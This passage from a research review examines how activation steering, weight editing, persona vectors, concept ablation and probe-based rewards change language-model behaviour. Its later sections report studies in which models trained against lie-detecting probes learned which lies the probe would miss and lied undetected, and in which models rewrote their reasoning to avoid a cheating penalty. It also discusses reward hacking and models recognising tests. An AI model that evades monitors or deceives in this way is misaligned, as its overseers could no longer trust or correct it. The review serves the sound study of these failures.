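The column v̂ is the steering vector v rescaled to length one, so the edit changes the output only in that direction. The row k̂ points along Wᵀv, which makes the edit strongest on inputs where the component already writes most strongly along v. λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output. If g is close to zero, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ grows with g and has the same sign. With a threshold of 0.2 and a divisor of 0.5, for example, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6, one with g = −0.3 gets −0.2, and one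 with g = 0.1 stays unchanged.

At the same level of general ability, the edited models did better than the best of three steering methods by 17.2% at refusing harmful requests, 9.8% at preferring truthful answers and 12.2% at reasoning more briefly.

The edit had to leave most components alone to preserve the model's other abilities. When the researchers removed the threshold, so that nearly every component received some change, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 58% on truthfulness, against 53% with the normal method. But its accuracy fell to zero on tests of common sense, programming and arithmetic. The truthfulness test only compares the probabilities the model gives to a true and a false answer, so a model can score well on it and still be useless for other tasks.

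Sun and colleagues also compared their method with fine-tuning. Training all the weights made models refuse more harmful requests, but it made them refuse harmless ones too and often sharply reduced their abilities. It improved truthfulness modestly, again with some loss of ability, and shortened reasoning about as much as steering did. Fine-tuning with rank-one updates had little effect on refusal, truthfulness or reasoning length.

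This comparison is unfair to behavioral training. The researchers trained the model only on examples that showed the desired behavior, but they also used examples that didn't when computing the steering vector. A model trained only on refusals will learn to refuse too much. The obvious remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers, as the automated agent in *A3* did. *Steer2Edit* therefore shows that an edit can beat careless training on a small dataset, but not how editing compares with the better training methods that automated researchers have since found.

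The edits for refusal and truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, and those for shorter reasoning on MLP neurons across many layers. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence of where the model produces each behavior. To support this, they edited only one kind of component at a time, and the edits worked much better on the kind where most of the original edits had fallen. But this is still evidence about where their edits work, and it may be weak evidence of where a model represents the truth, since Wang and Veitch could improve truthfulness through heads picked at random.

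### Do edits survive later training?

An edit is permanent only if nobody trains the model again. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then trained them further for ordinary purposes. One of their edits made answers shorter by amplifying a direction d for brevity:

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

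Here *a* sets the strength. Like an update in *Steer2Edit*, the change is a column along the steering direction times a row along Wᵀd.

The edit cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. Reinforcement learning on human preferences left it at 59. After supervised fine-tuning it was 69, but the models differed widely. Three Llama models still gave short answers or gave shorter ones, a Qwen model lost most of the effect, and SOLAR returned to its original length.

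The researchers also edited a behavior related to safety. On average, supervised fine-tuning removed most of that edit's effect, while reinforcement learning removed almost none. The two kinds of training used different data, so the result doesn't show that either one preserves edits better than the other. Glass and colleagues think the difference depends on how strongly the data conflicts with the edit. About one in a thousand of the fine-tuning examples directly rewarded the original behavior, yet that seems to have been enough to bring much of it back.

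Further training reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights, even when the old behavior returned. The models must have recovered the behavior without undoing the edit, perhaps through mechanisms they already had, although the researchers did not trace which ones. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a change in one place can override information from another, except that here later training overrode the edit.

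So a developer can't confirm that a repair still works by checking that the edit is in the weights, only by testing the model's behavior. Checking the weights could still help an outside auditor find out whether someone has tampered with a model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal which layer someone edited.

Glass and colleagues did not include models that had learned the same behaviors through training alone, so their results don't show that edits are less durable than behavioral training. The relearning tests by Guo and colleagues suggest that durability depends partly on what an edit changes, because edits to the lookup layers resisted even training meant to restore the facts. For edits like theirs, Glass and colleagues recommend retesting the behavior after any further training. When developers control how the model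 runs, Glass and colleagues prefer steering its activations instead, because developers can recompute the steering vector after each update.

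## Does changing activations while the model runs fix it?

Steering is the least invasive way to intervene on a model because it doesn't change the weights, so there is nothing to undo if the attempt fails.

Steering vectors are usually computed from contrasting examples. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) collected 72 responses that expressed a concept and 72 that did not, for each of 500 concepts. They ran a model on the responses, subtracted the second set's average activation from the first's, and rescaled the result to length one to get the steering vector v. The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar, but any difference besides the concept also stays in v. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks caution and the second tracks length. If the cautious examples average (3, 2) and the others average (1, 1), then v points along (2, 1), and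 steering toward caution also makes answers longer.

The developer must also choose the strength α. A weak push may do nothing, while a strong one damages the answer. *AxBench* scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the user's instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F), then combines the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any part is zero. A moderate push that gets 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency scores 1.5 overall. A harder push might express the concept fully but get only 1 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. Wu and colleagues found that relevance fell steadily as they raised the strength, whichever steering method they used. In the earlier layers they tested, even the concept score began to fall after a certain point.

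### The missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether such methods can correct mistakes with serious consequences. They gave two small models 400 patient messages and notes and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous and 256 benign. A physician had invented 200 of the cases, and 132 of these were hazardous. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, and only 12 were hazardous.

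Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. But a linear probe on its activations at layer 23, near the end of the model, scored a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time (this measure is called AUROC, or AUC).

Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% from the 98% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior. But the 45% is a share of hazards, while the 98% comes from comparing pairs of cases. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of all cases correctly, while Qwen answered 70% correctly. The difference is still large, and the researchers tried four ways of using a model's internals to close it.

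The first used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can turn up or down. For each case, the researchers adjusted the 20 concepts most closely linked to that type of hazard. Oddly, turning them off worked best. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards and lost 29 correct detections, so the choice of concepts apparently made no difference.

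An SAE trained at layer 14 of Qwen had 3,695 features linked to hazardous cases. Fixing the top 20 at their average level in the hazards that Qwen had flagged did not change the outcome of any hazardous case, and neither did fixing them at twice that level.

They also used the logit lens to find the layer where flagged and missed hazards differed most in how highly the model ranked words such as "911" and "emergency". At that layer, 22, they added the average activation over flagged hazards minus the average over missed ones, which they call activation patching. Their last method, the truthfulness separator vector, uses the same formula at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate. The two methods are nearly the same operation at neighboring layers, so their similar results aren't surprising.

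| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Total detected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off hazard concepts (Steerling-8B, invented cases only) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 47, then 39 of 132 |
| Fixing SAE features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 65, then 65 of 144 |
| Activation patching at strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 65, then 76 of 144 |
| Truthfulness separator vector at strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | 65, then 80 of 144 |

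The separator vector has the best result. It corrected 19 hazards and lost 4, so the total rose to

65 + 19 − 4 = 80

and the detection rate from 45% to 56%. Sixty of the 79 missed hazards stayed missed.

Even this gain is uncertain. At strength 1, the separator vector corrected five hazards and lost five, no better than a random vector, which corrected seven and lost seven. At strength 5, the separator vector gained ten detections overall while a random one lost six, which is good evidence that the direction matters. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10. They also computed and tested the separator vector on the same 144 hazards, so it might do worse on new patients.

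The biggest omission is that Basu and colleagues don't report how many benign cases Qwen wrongly flagged after steering. Before steering, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 256. If steering made Qwen flag another 10% of the 216 cases it had correctly cleared, the 15 extra detections would come with about 22 extra false alarms. A clinic might accept that, but it would need the actual count to decide.

### Why a readable hazard may not change the answer

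As with any probe, high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues trace this problem to the period 2016–2019, when researchers used probes to catalogue a great deal of information in activations. They still urge care about what the presence of that information implies.

In the medical study, the probe already reached an AUROC of 96% at the earliest layer, where a model has done little more than look up the words in its input. Notes about overdoses use different words from routine messages, and a classifier trained on physicians' labels can learn which words matter even if the model has made no judgment about danger. The mixture of cases also made hazardous ones easier to identify. A classifier that recognized only which cases were invented, and called all of those hazardous, would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of 83%. The probe may therefore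 have learned from its labels some of the knowledge that Basu and colleagues attribute to Qwen.

Even if Qwen represents the hazard, its later layers may not use that representation to produce the answer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the hazard appears only in the second, and whether the later layers raise an alarm depends only on the first. A probe on the second number would detect the hazard perfectly, but changing that number would never change the answer. Qwen seems to partly fit this example. The direction that separates hazardous from benign cases and the one that separates flagged from missed hazards have a cosine similarity of 0.50, so a push of 10 along either one moves the activations by only 5 along the other.

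The same distinction could explain why the SAE features had no effect, since Basu and colleagues chose them by how strongly they were associated with hazardous inputs rather than by their effect on the output. *AxBench* had already found SAE steering weak. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) suggests this is because most features either respond to something in the input or drive something in the output, and few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE's steering scores.

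Their SAE was also poor. They trained it on activations from only these 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token, which is not very sparse. More than a fifth of the features passed the test for a link to hazards, so passing was weak evidence about any one feature. Changing the SAE features had no effect at all, which is suspicious because even a random vector at strength 1 changed 14 outcomes. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change, but it may have been too small to matter, or a software fault may have kept it from reaching the rest of the model.

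The choice of layer and strength could also explain some of the failures. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering vectors usually work best about halfway through a model. The SAE was at that depth, but the separator vector was at a much later layer, chosen because the probe worked well there. Wu and colleagues scaled each push to the largest activation they had measured for the concept, while Basu and colleagues used fixed strengths from 0.5 to 10. Basu and colleagues got their best result at 10, so a stronger push might have done better.

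A more basic problem is that the researchers overcounted the hazards Qwen missed. They searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", but Qwen often wrote things like "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. With a better search, its detection rate before steering was 73% and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39, so about half of the supposed misses were answers that did recommend action. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their estimates of the interventions' effects, because they searched steered and unsteered answers in the same way. But they made the separator vector by comparing flagged hazards with missed ones, so it may partly encode word choice, and some of the 19 corrections could be changes of wording.

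The study tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, each on one task, so it can't show what would happen in larger models. A much larger model might detect nearly all of these hazards, leaving little to correct. It might respond better to steering, or its later layers might compensate for the steering more effectively. The study also didn't test fine-tuning, so its evidence that steering corrected few errors doesn't show that behavioral training would have corrected more.

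Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe to flag doubtful cases for a person to review, without changing the model's answers. This would be purely diagnostic, and it would work even if the model never uses the information the probe reads.

### AxBench and its successors

*AxBench* directly compared steering with ordinary methods. Wu and colleagues had two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, answer everyday instructions while working an unrelated concept into the reply. They also tested how well most of the methods detected the same concepts in text.

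| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering toward it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns a change to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
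| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly worked best, and all three kinds of fine-tuning beat every steering method. The probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. The line between steering and fine-tuning is not sharp, though, because Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning even though it changes activations and leaves the original weights alone.

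*AxBench* compares steering with prompting on tasks that suit prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, note that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to a developer who just wants the behavior. But *AxBench* only tests whether a method can get a willing model to do something like mention baseball, which is very different from correcting a model that ignores its instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that many of the concepts in *AxBench* are very fine-grained, and that its instructions were not designed to test them.

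Later methods have narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen labeled SAE features using users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Their SAE steering performed almost as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, overtook prompting on this benchmark by imitating it. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. An ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their version decides how hard to push from the activation itself:

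h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are learned. The middle term works like a probe that finds the tokens where steering should be applied. The researchers trained one such intervention in every layer to jointly reproduce the activations that a successful prompt would cause. The interventions scored 0.871 on the 2B model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9B model, against 1.075 for prompting. However, the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the user's instruction.

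The same approach did slightly better than prompting at giving three models bad traits, including sycophancy, while keeping their answers equally coherent. Those tests only added traits, so they don't show that steering could remove one a model already has. On instructions about format, prompting still did better on two of the four models. The method is also trained on examples of the behavior it is meant to produce, which limits its value for faults that no prompt can correct.

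Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, then tested whether the higher scores came with side effects. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Besides the target concept, they measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method expressed the concept better than prompting did without causing more side effects overall. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but the other measures worsened by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale.

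Stronger interventions generally had larger side effects, and learned interventions tended to offer a better trade-off than simple differences in averages. Yang and colleagues also tested vectors built from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept often still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A developer who checks only whether the target behavior carries over to new inputs could miss this drop in quality.

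### Predicting the side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behavior changes others. They listed 67 behaviors, from concision to detecting harmful intent, and computed a steering vector for each in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They could not reliably steer 15 to 20 of the behaviors in each model. For the rest, they tried five steering strengths on 96 prompts, and another model rated every answer on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4.

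Steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. The researchers had kept the strength low enough to avoid broken text, so an answer can read well and still have changed in many ways. Nearly two thirds of the variation followed one pattern, with models becoming either more elaborate or more terse.

Ong and colleagues found that a common check for the side effects of steering doesn't work. The check compares the direction of a steering vector with that of the vector for a behavior that must not change, such as refusal. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Similarity can't predict these opposite effects because it is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering. It explained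 at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and vectors with low similarity to the refusal vector could still change refusal.

Their own forecast uses only ordinary, unsteered answers. They learn a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the layer where they steer, and train a probe r for each behavior at the later layer. The predicted effect of a steering vector v is then

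r · (Wv)

The researchers estimate how the change to the activations will look a few layers later, then apply the probe to that estimate. For the 10% of side effects they predicted to be largest, they correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58% of cases.

Ong and colleagues overstate their results when they call side effects "largely predictable". The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, even though they tested only behaviors that their probes could detect well. The forecast was also worse at picking out the largest effects than knowing which behaviors tend to change under any steering. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

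### When steering is still useful

Steering suits urgent problems because a developer can try it without retraining the model and stop at any time. Yang and colleagues see its adjustable strength as its main remaining advantage, since a prompt has no setting to raise gradually. Steering is therefore a reasonable stopgap while someone prepares better training data, if the developer tests the side effects first.

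Changing activations can also improve on prompting alone. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined the two, Gemma 2 9B followed 93.1% of formatting instructions, up from 85.7% with prompting alone, with almost no loss of coherence. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved from 72.5% to 89.8%, but its answers became somewhat less coherent.

The other good use is when nobody can supply the right outputs for training. For example, Anthropic used a vector from two contrasting prompts to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognizing tests. However, this advantage is mostly limited to simpler methods. Heyman and Vandeputte's method needed 72 example responses for each *AxBench* concept, and a developer who has those examples could also use them for fine-tuning.

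## Can internals guide training and still serve as a check?

Developers can also use a steering vector or a probe during training and then remove it, leaving its effect in the weights. This combines diagnosis and intervention, because the same reading that reveals a trait also influences what the model learns. However, a tool that shaped the training may no longer be reliable for checking the result.

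### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space for character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination or "evil". A persona vector starts from a trait that the developer has named, whereas OpenAI found its persona features by searching through an SAE's dictionary.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute a persona vector v for a trait. A language model answers questions that invite the trait, once when instructed to show it and once when instructed to do the opposite. Another model discards the answers that don't fit the instruction. The researchers then run the model under study on both sets of answers and take the difference in average activations as v, as they would for an ordinary steering vector.

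Chen and Arditi's team proposed using these vectors to screen training data. A developer can measure how far the activations extend along a vector on each training answer and on the model's own answer to the same prompt, then compare the two. Suppose the training answers average 4 units along the vector for sycophancy and the model's own answers average 1. Training on this data will probably make the model more sycophantic, so the developer can drop the examples with the largest differences. This use is purely diagnostic, because the vector only helps to choose the data.

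The team also proposed preventative steering, in which the developer uses the vector to push the model toward the trait while training on the flawed data, then removes the vector after training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it.

As a simple example of how this could work, suppose the training answers fit best when the activations extend 3 units along v, and the error is the squared distance from 3. If the developer adds nothing, a model that starts at 0 has an error of 9, and training moves it up to 3. If the developer adds 3 units, the error is already 0, so training leaves the model at 0. If the developer adds 7 units, the total is 4 units too high, the error is 16, and training moves the model's own contribution down to −4, where it stays after the developer removes the vector.

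Grant and colleagues, two of whom work at Goodfire, found signs of such overshooting. Without the vector, training on "evil" answers pushed the activations further along v. With the vector, the push reversed for all six traits they tested. At strengths that worked, the vector could also raise the training error. But when they deleted this part of the training signal, the protection weakened but did not disappear, so the example explains at most part of the effect.

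Preventative steering worked well when the training data was only moderately evil. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.3 out of 100 for evil after training on moderately evil answers without steering, and 1.3 after training with it. For extremely evil answers, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length gave almost no protection. The method could also partly repair a model that was already evil. When such a model was trained further on evil answers, it scored 61 points lower with steering than without it.

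The protection also interfered with harmless learning. In one experiment, the researchers wrote all the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still have been able to learn. Without the vector, the trained model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals and had an evil score of 91.9. With the vector, those figures fell to 50.8% and 37.5. Stronger settings nearly eliminated the evil behavior but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

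A standard test of general knowledge would not reveal this kind of side effect. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, recommend the method because it preserves scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, confirmed this on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths. But the traits often remained, with sycophancy scores between 28% and 76% and hallucination scores between 70% and 95% at the highest strength.

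Steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. In the largest model, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 91.2% to 6.3%. Training on hallucinated answers had weakened refusals, so steering may mostly have counteracted that damage. Steering against sycophancy raised the same model's compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes could be noise.

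Preventative steering also makes the vector less useful for checking the model afterward. In the example above, training lowered the activations along v because v was being added, and would have done so even if the model had kept the trait in another form. A low reading along v is therefore weak evidence that the trait is gone. Grant and colleagues instead had another model judge the answers.

### Removing a concept during training

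Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the unwanted concept away instead of supplying it. For a direction v̂ of length one, the developer replaces each activation with

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

If v̂ is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The method also removes this direction from the backward pass, in which the training algorithm computes how to change the weights. The model then can't reduce its error by using the concept, so it must fit the data another way. After training, the developer stops removing the direction.

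Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, explains when such a method should work. Training tends to find the easiest way to reduce error. If the model can only do well on the data by restoring the concept, it will probably get around the ablation. But the ablation only has to make the unwanted solution slightly harder to learn if another is nearly as easy. For instance, a model trained on insecure code could learn a narrow coding habit instead of a generally malicious persona. Nanda worked on CAFT and says only that it "seems to somewhat work" for this purpose.

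A comparison with other methods was less favorable. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in nine setups with five model families. The paper argues that a method can look good simply because it stops a model from learning or generalizing much. The training data therefore always taught a good trait together with a bad one, and a method had to keep the good trait while suppressing the bad one. In one setup, a model trained on reckless French-language advice about extreme sports was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

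On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting (asking for the bad behavior during training). The researchers' own method, the inoculation adapter, gave the best results. They first train the adapter, a small set of added weights, only on examples of the bad trait. They then attach it and keep it fixed while the model learns the task, and remove it at the end. This follows the same logic as preventative steering but doesn't require finding a direction in the activations.

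The results differ widely between setups, and the averages are too uncertain to show that the adapters are better. Still, the study shows no clear advantage for methods that use the model's internals. Riché and colleagues also cite a report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training, a much more realistic setting than theirs. Vectors may help most when no prompt can bring out the bad trait. In three such setups, preventative steering worked in two, CAFT did slightly better than prompting, and the adapters worked in all three.

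### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire wants this kind of control to become routine. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) describes a plan to use interpretability to decide what a model learns from each training example. Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again. Goodfire wants them to see what an example would teach before the model learns it.

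Its illustration is a text in which a model does simple math while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts teaches both. To separate them, Goodfire calculates a score for each SAE feature:

score = average over tokens of z(d·g)

Here z is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how the error changes when the activations change slightly. A large score means training on the text would strongly affect that feature. The list for this text included math and pirate speech, but also irrelevant features such as encouraging language. A developer, or a language model given written principles, could then choose which changes to keep.

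Goodfire says removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work because the model learns pirate speech another way. It says other algorithms succeed by "not fighting backprop", meaning that they don't resist what the model learns from the data, but the essay doesn't explain how they work. Goodfire also concedes that ordinary training on paired answers, with and without pirate speech, might solve this example. The company says its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviors, so the essay is better evidence of its plans than of its current abilities.

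### Probes as a reward against hallucination

Goodfire's main demonstration is an attempt to reduce false claims in long answers. Checking such answers takes a lot of work because someone has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that work by training probes to do the checking.

They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and a dataset of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. The researchers then trained one probe on Gemma's activations to locate claims and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flags a claim, they prompt Gemma separately to keep, retract or correct it.

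Reinforcement learning taught Gemma to respond well to this prompt. One probe graded retractions and another graded corrections, and the total reward was

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

An unchanged copy of Gemma judged legibility and relevance by reading the text. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, an unreadable reply would earn little even if the probe gave it a high score. Over the first 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

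The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of the reduction did not come from the model learning to write accurate answers.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 58% |
| Trained model with corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Original model with probes and inserted corrections | Comparable to 31% |
| Trained model with no corrections | 10% |

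Inserting corrections into an unfinished answer seemed to make the model more careful in the rest of it. This effect accounted for 35 of the 58 percentage points, and it works partly without reinforcement learning (third row). To get the full benefit, a developer would have to keep the probes running after release and generate 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim. The result is therefore better evidence for monitoring a model while it writes than for repairing its weights.

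The system also left many errors in place. The probes caught 56 of every 100 false claims the trained model made. Of those 56, the model corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and handled about 24 badly.

Training had few visible side effects. Gemma made almost as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become evasive. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. But the same Gemini setup that supplied the probes' training labels also measured the final hallucination rate. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which helps, but any systematic errors by Gemini would affect both the training and the test.

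### What a frozen copy protects

Prasad and colleagues ran the probes that graded the model on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, to keep the model from learning to evade them. The copy processed the trained model's text, and the probes scored the copy's activations. Changes in the trained model's own activations therefore affected its reward only if they changed its text.

This is close to how developers already use reward models. A commenter on Nanda's post observed that a common kind of reward model is a language model with what amounts to a linear probe on its last layer. Goodfire's probes read the activations with less compute, but they still reward the trained model for its text, not for any particular internal state.

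After training, Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes still worked on the new model's own activations. The success rates for corrections and retractions were essentially the same as with the frozen copy, so training had apparently left these representations intact. Goodfire takes this as evidence that fears about training with probes are exaggerated. The evidence is good for hallucination, but hallucination is a relatively easy case. The reward didn't favor false claims, so the model could gain at least as much by writing better corrections as by fooling the probes.

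### The most forbidden technique

The objection to using probes in this way is older than Goodfire's work. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes two versions of it. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves a model's thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique". He wants developers to train only on a model's final output, so that they can still use its internals to detect misbehavior.

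If a developer penalizes a model during training for whatever a deception probe flags, the model can avoid the penalty by being honest or by being deceptive in a way the probe misses. The training signal is the same in both cases. If training produces a deceptive model, the developer can no longer detect its deception with the probe that once revealed it.

Byrnes agrees that using internals to train language models in a straightforward way is "almost definitely a very bad idea". He defends a narrower possibility, based on how he thinks human compassion works. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. According to Byrnes, this doesn't ruin people's beliefs because the reward changes what they want, while a separate learning process keeps their beliefs accurate. Language models lack this separation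 because one training process can change everything.

A frozen copy offers a limited version of this protection, because the reward can't alter the activations that the probe reads. Byrnes later warned that if a model happens to deceive in a way the probe misses, the reward will make that deception more frequent, even though nothing pushed the model to develop it. This warning also applies to frozen copies.

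*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect pressure. The pressure is direct when the training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the probe's score, because it can then change the activations specifically to lower that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the score only to decide which responses to make more likely, so it creates no direct pressure to manipulate the activations. It still creates indirect pressure, and experiments are needed to find out how much that matters.

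### When training produced honesty or evasion

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran an experiment in which lying was rewarded. They built 65,000 conversations in which a user asks about something in the model's instructions, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the instructions. In one, an executive asks whether an app has had any problems, and the model either admits to a recent fault or denies it.

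The researchers trained a linear probe on a small Llama model to detect the lies. They simulated people who preferred a lie unless the probe detected it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a detected lie −1. The researchers used these preferences to train models in two ways. In one, which they call off-policy, the model learned from fixed pairs of answers. In the other, the model wrote several answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

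| How the model learned | Lies the probe caught during labeling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| From its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| From its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

Training with a detector can produce real honesty, but a moderately worse detector can produce a model that lies almost all the time. For models that learned from their own answers, lying rose sharply once the probe caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies.

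The rewards alone don't explain why the change came so early. If the probe catches a share t of lies and the model can't predict which ones, a lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying scores more on average than the 1 point for the truth only when t, the share of lies the probe catches, is below one third. Models that began to lie when the probe still caught two thirds of lies must therefore have learned which lies it would miss. Models trained on fixed pairs had little chance to learn this because they never saw how their own answers scored.

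These models evaded a probe that, like Goodfire's, read the original model's activations, so running the probe on a frozen copy doesn't prevent evasion by itself. The incentives in the rest of the reward seem to matter more. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a lie that escaped the probe earned twice as much reward as the truth, whereas in Goodfire's, a false correction that escaped the probe earned no more than a good one.

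Keeping the trained model close to an honest one also helped. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for departing from an earlier model's probabilities, as measured by the KL divergence. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying almost to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

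Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training on fixed examples, and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model. This advice conflicts with current practice, as they partly acknowledge, because developers of reasoning models rely heavily on learning from the model's own attempts and use increasingly weak penalties. Cundy and Gleave also counted only direct contradictions of the instructions as lies, and used models with at most 8 billion weights. Larger models may have clearer internal signs of deception, but they may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

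Other studies have had mixed results. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and its reasoning changed in ways that avoided the penalty. They also cite a study in which a probe for sycophancy helped select better answers and reduced sycophancy.

### Keeping some tools for the final test

One way to preserve a check is to use some tools for training and others for testing. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training, and slower ones, such as activation oracles or investigating agents, before release. The company calls such solutions hypothetical and acknowledges that they would work only if the tools were different enough. Many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that violated those assumptions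 could evade all of these tools.

There is little evidence that other detectors still work after training has made one unreliable. Many of the lies that evaded Cundy and Gleave's probe still received higher scores than true answers did, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. That helps only a developer who suspects the original threshold has stopped working. Cundy and Gleave also advise developers to keep other monitors out of training, but they did not test how well a different kind of detector would work.

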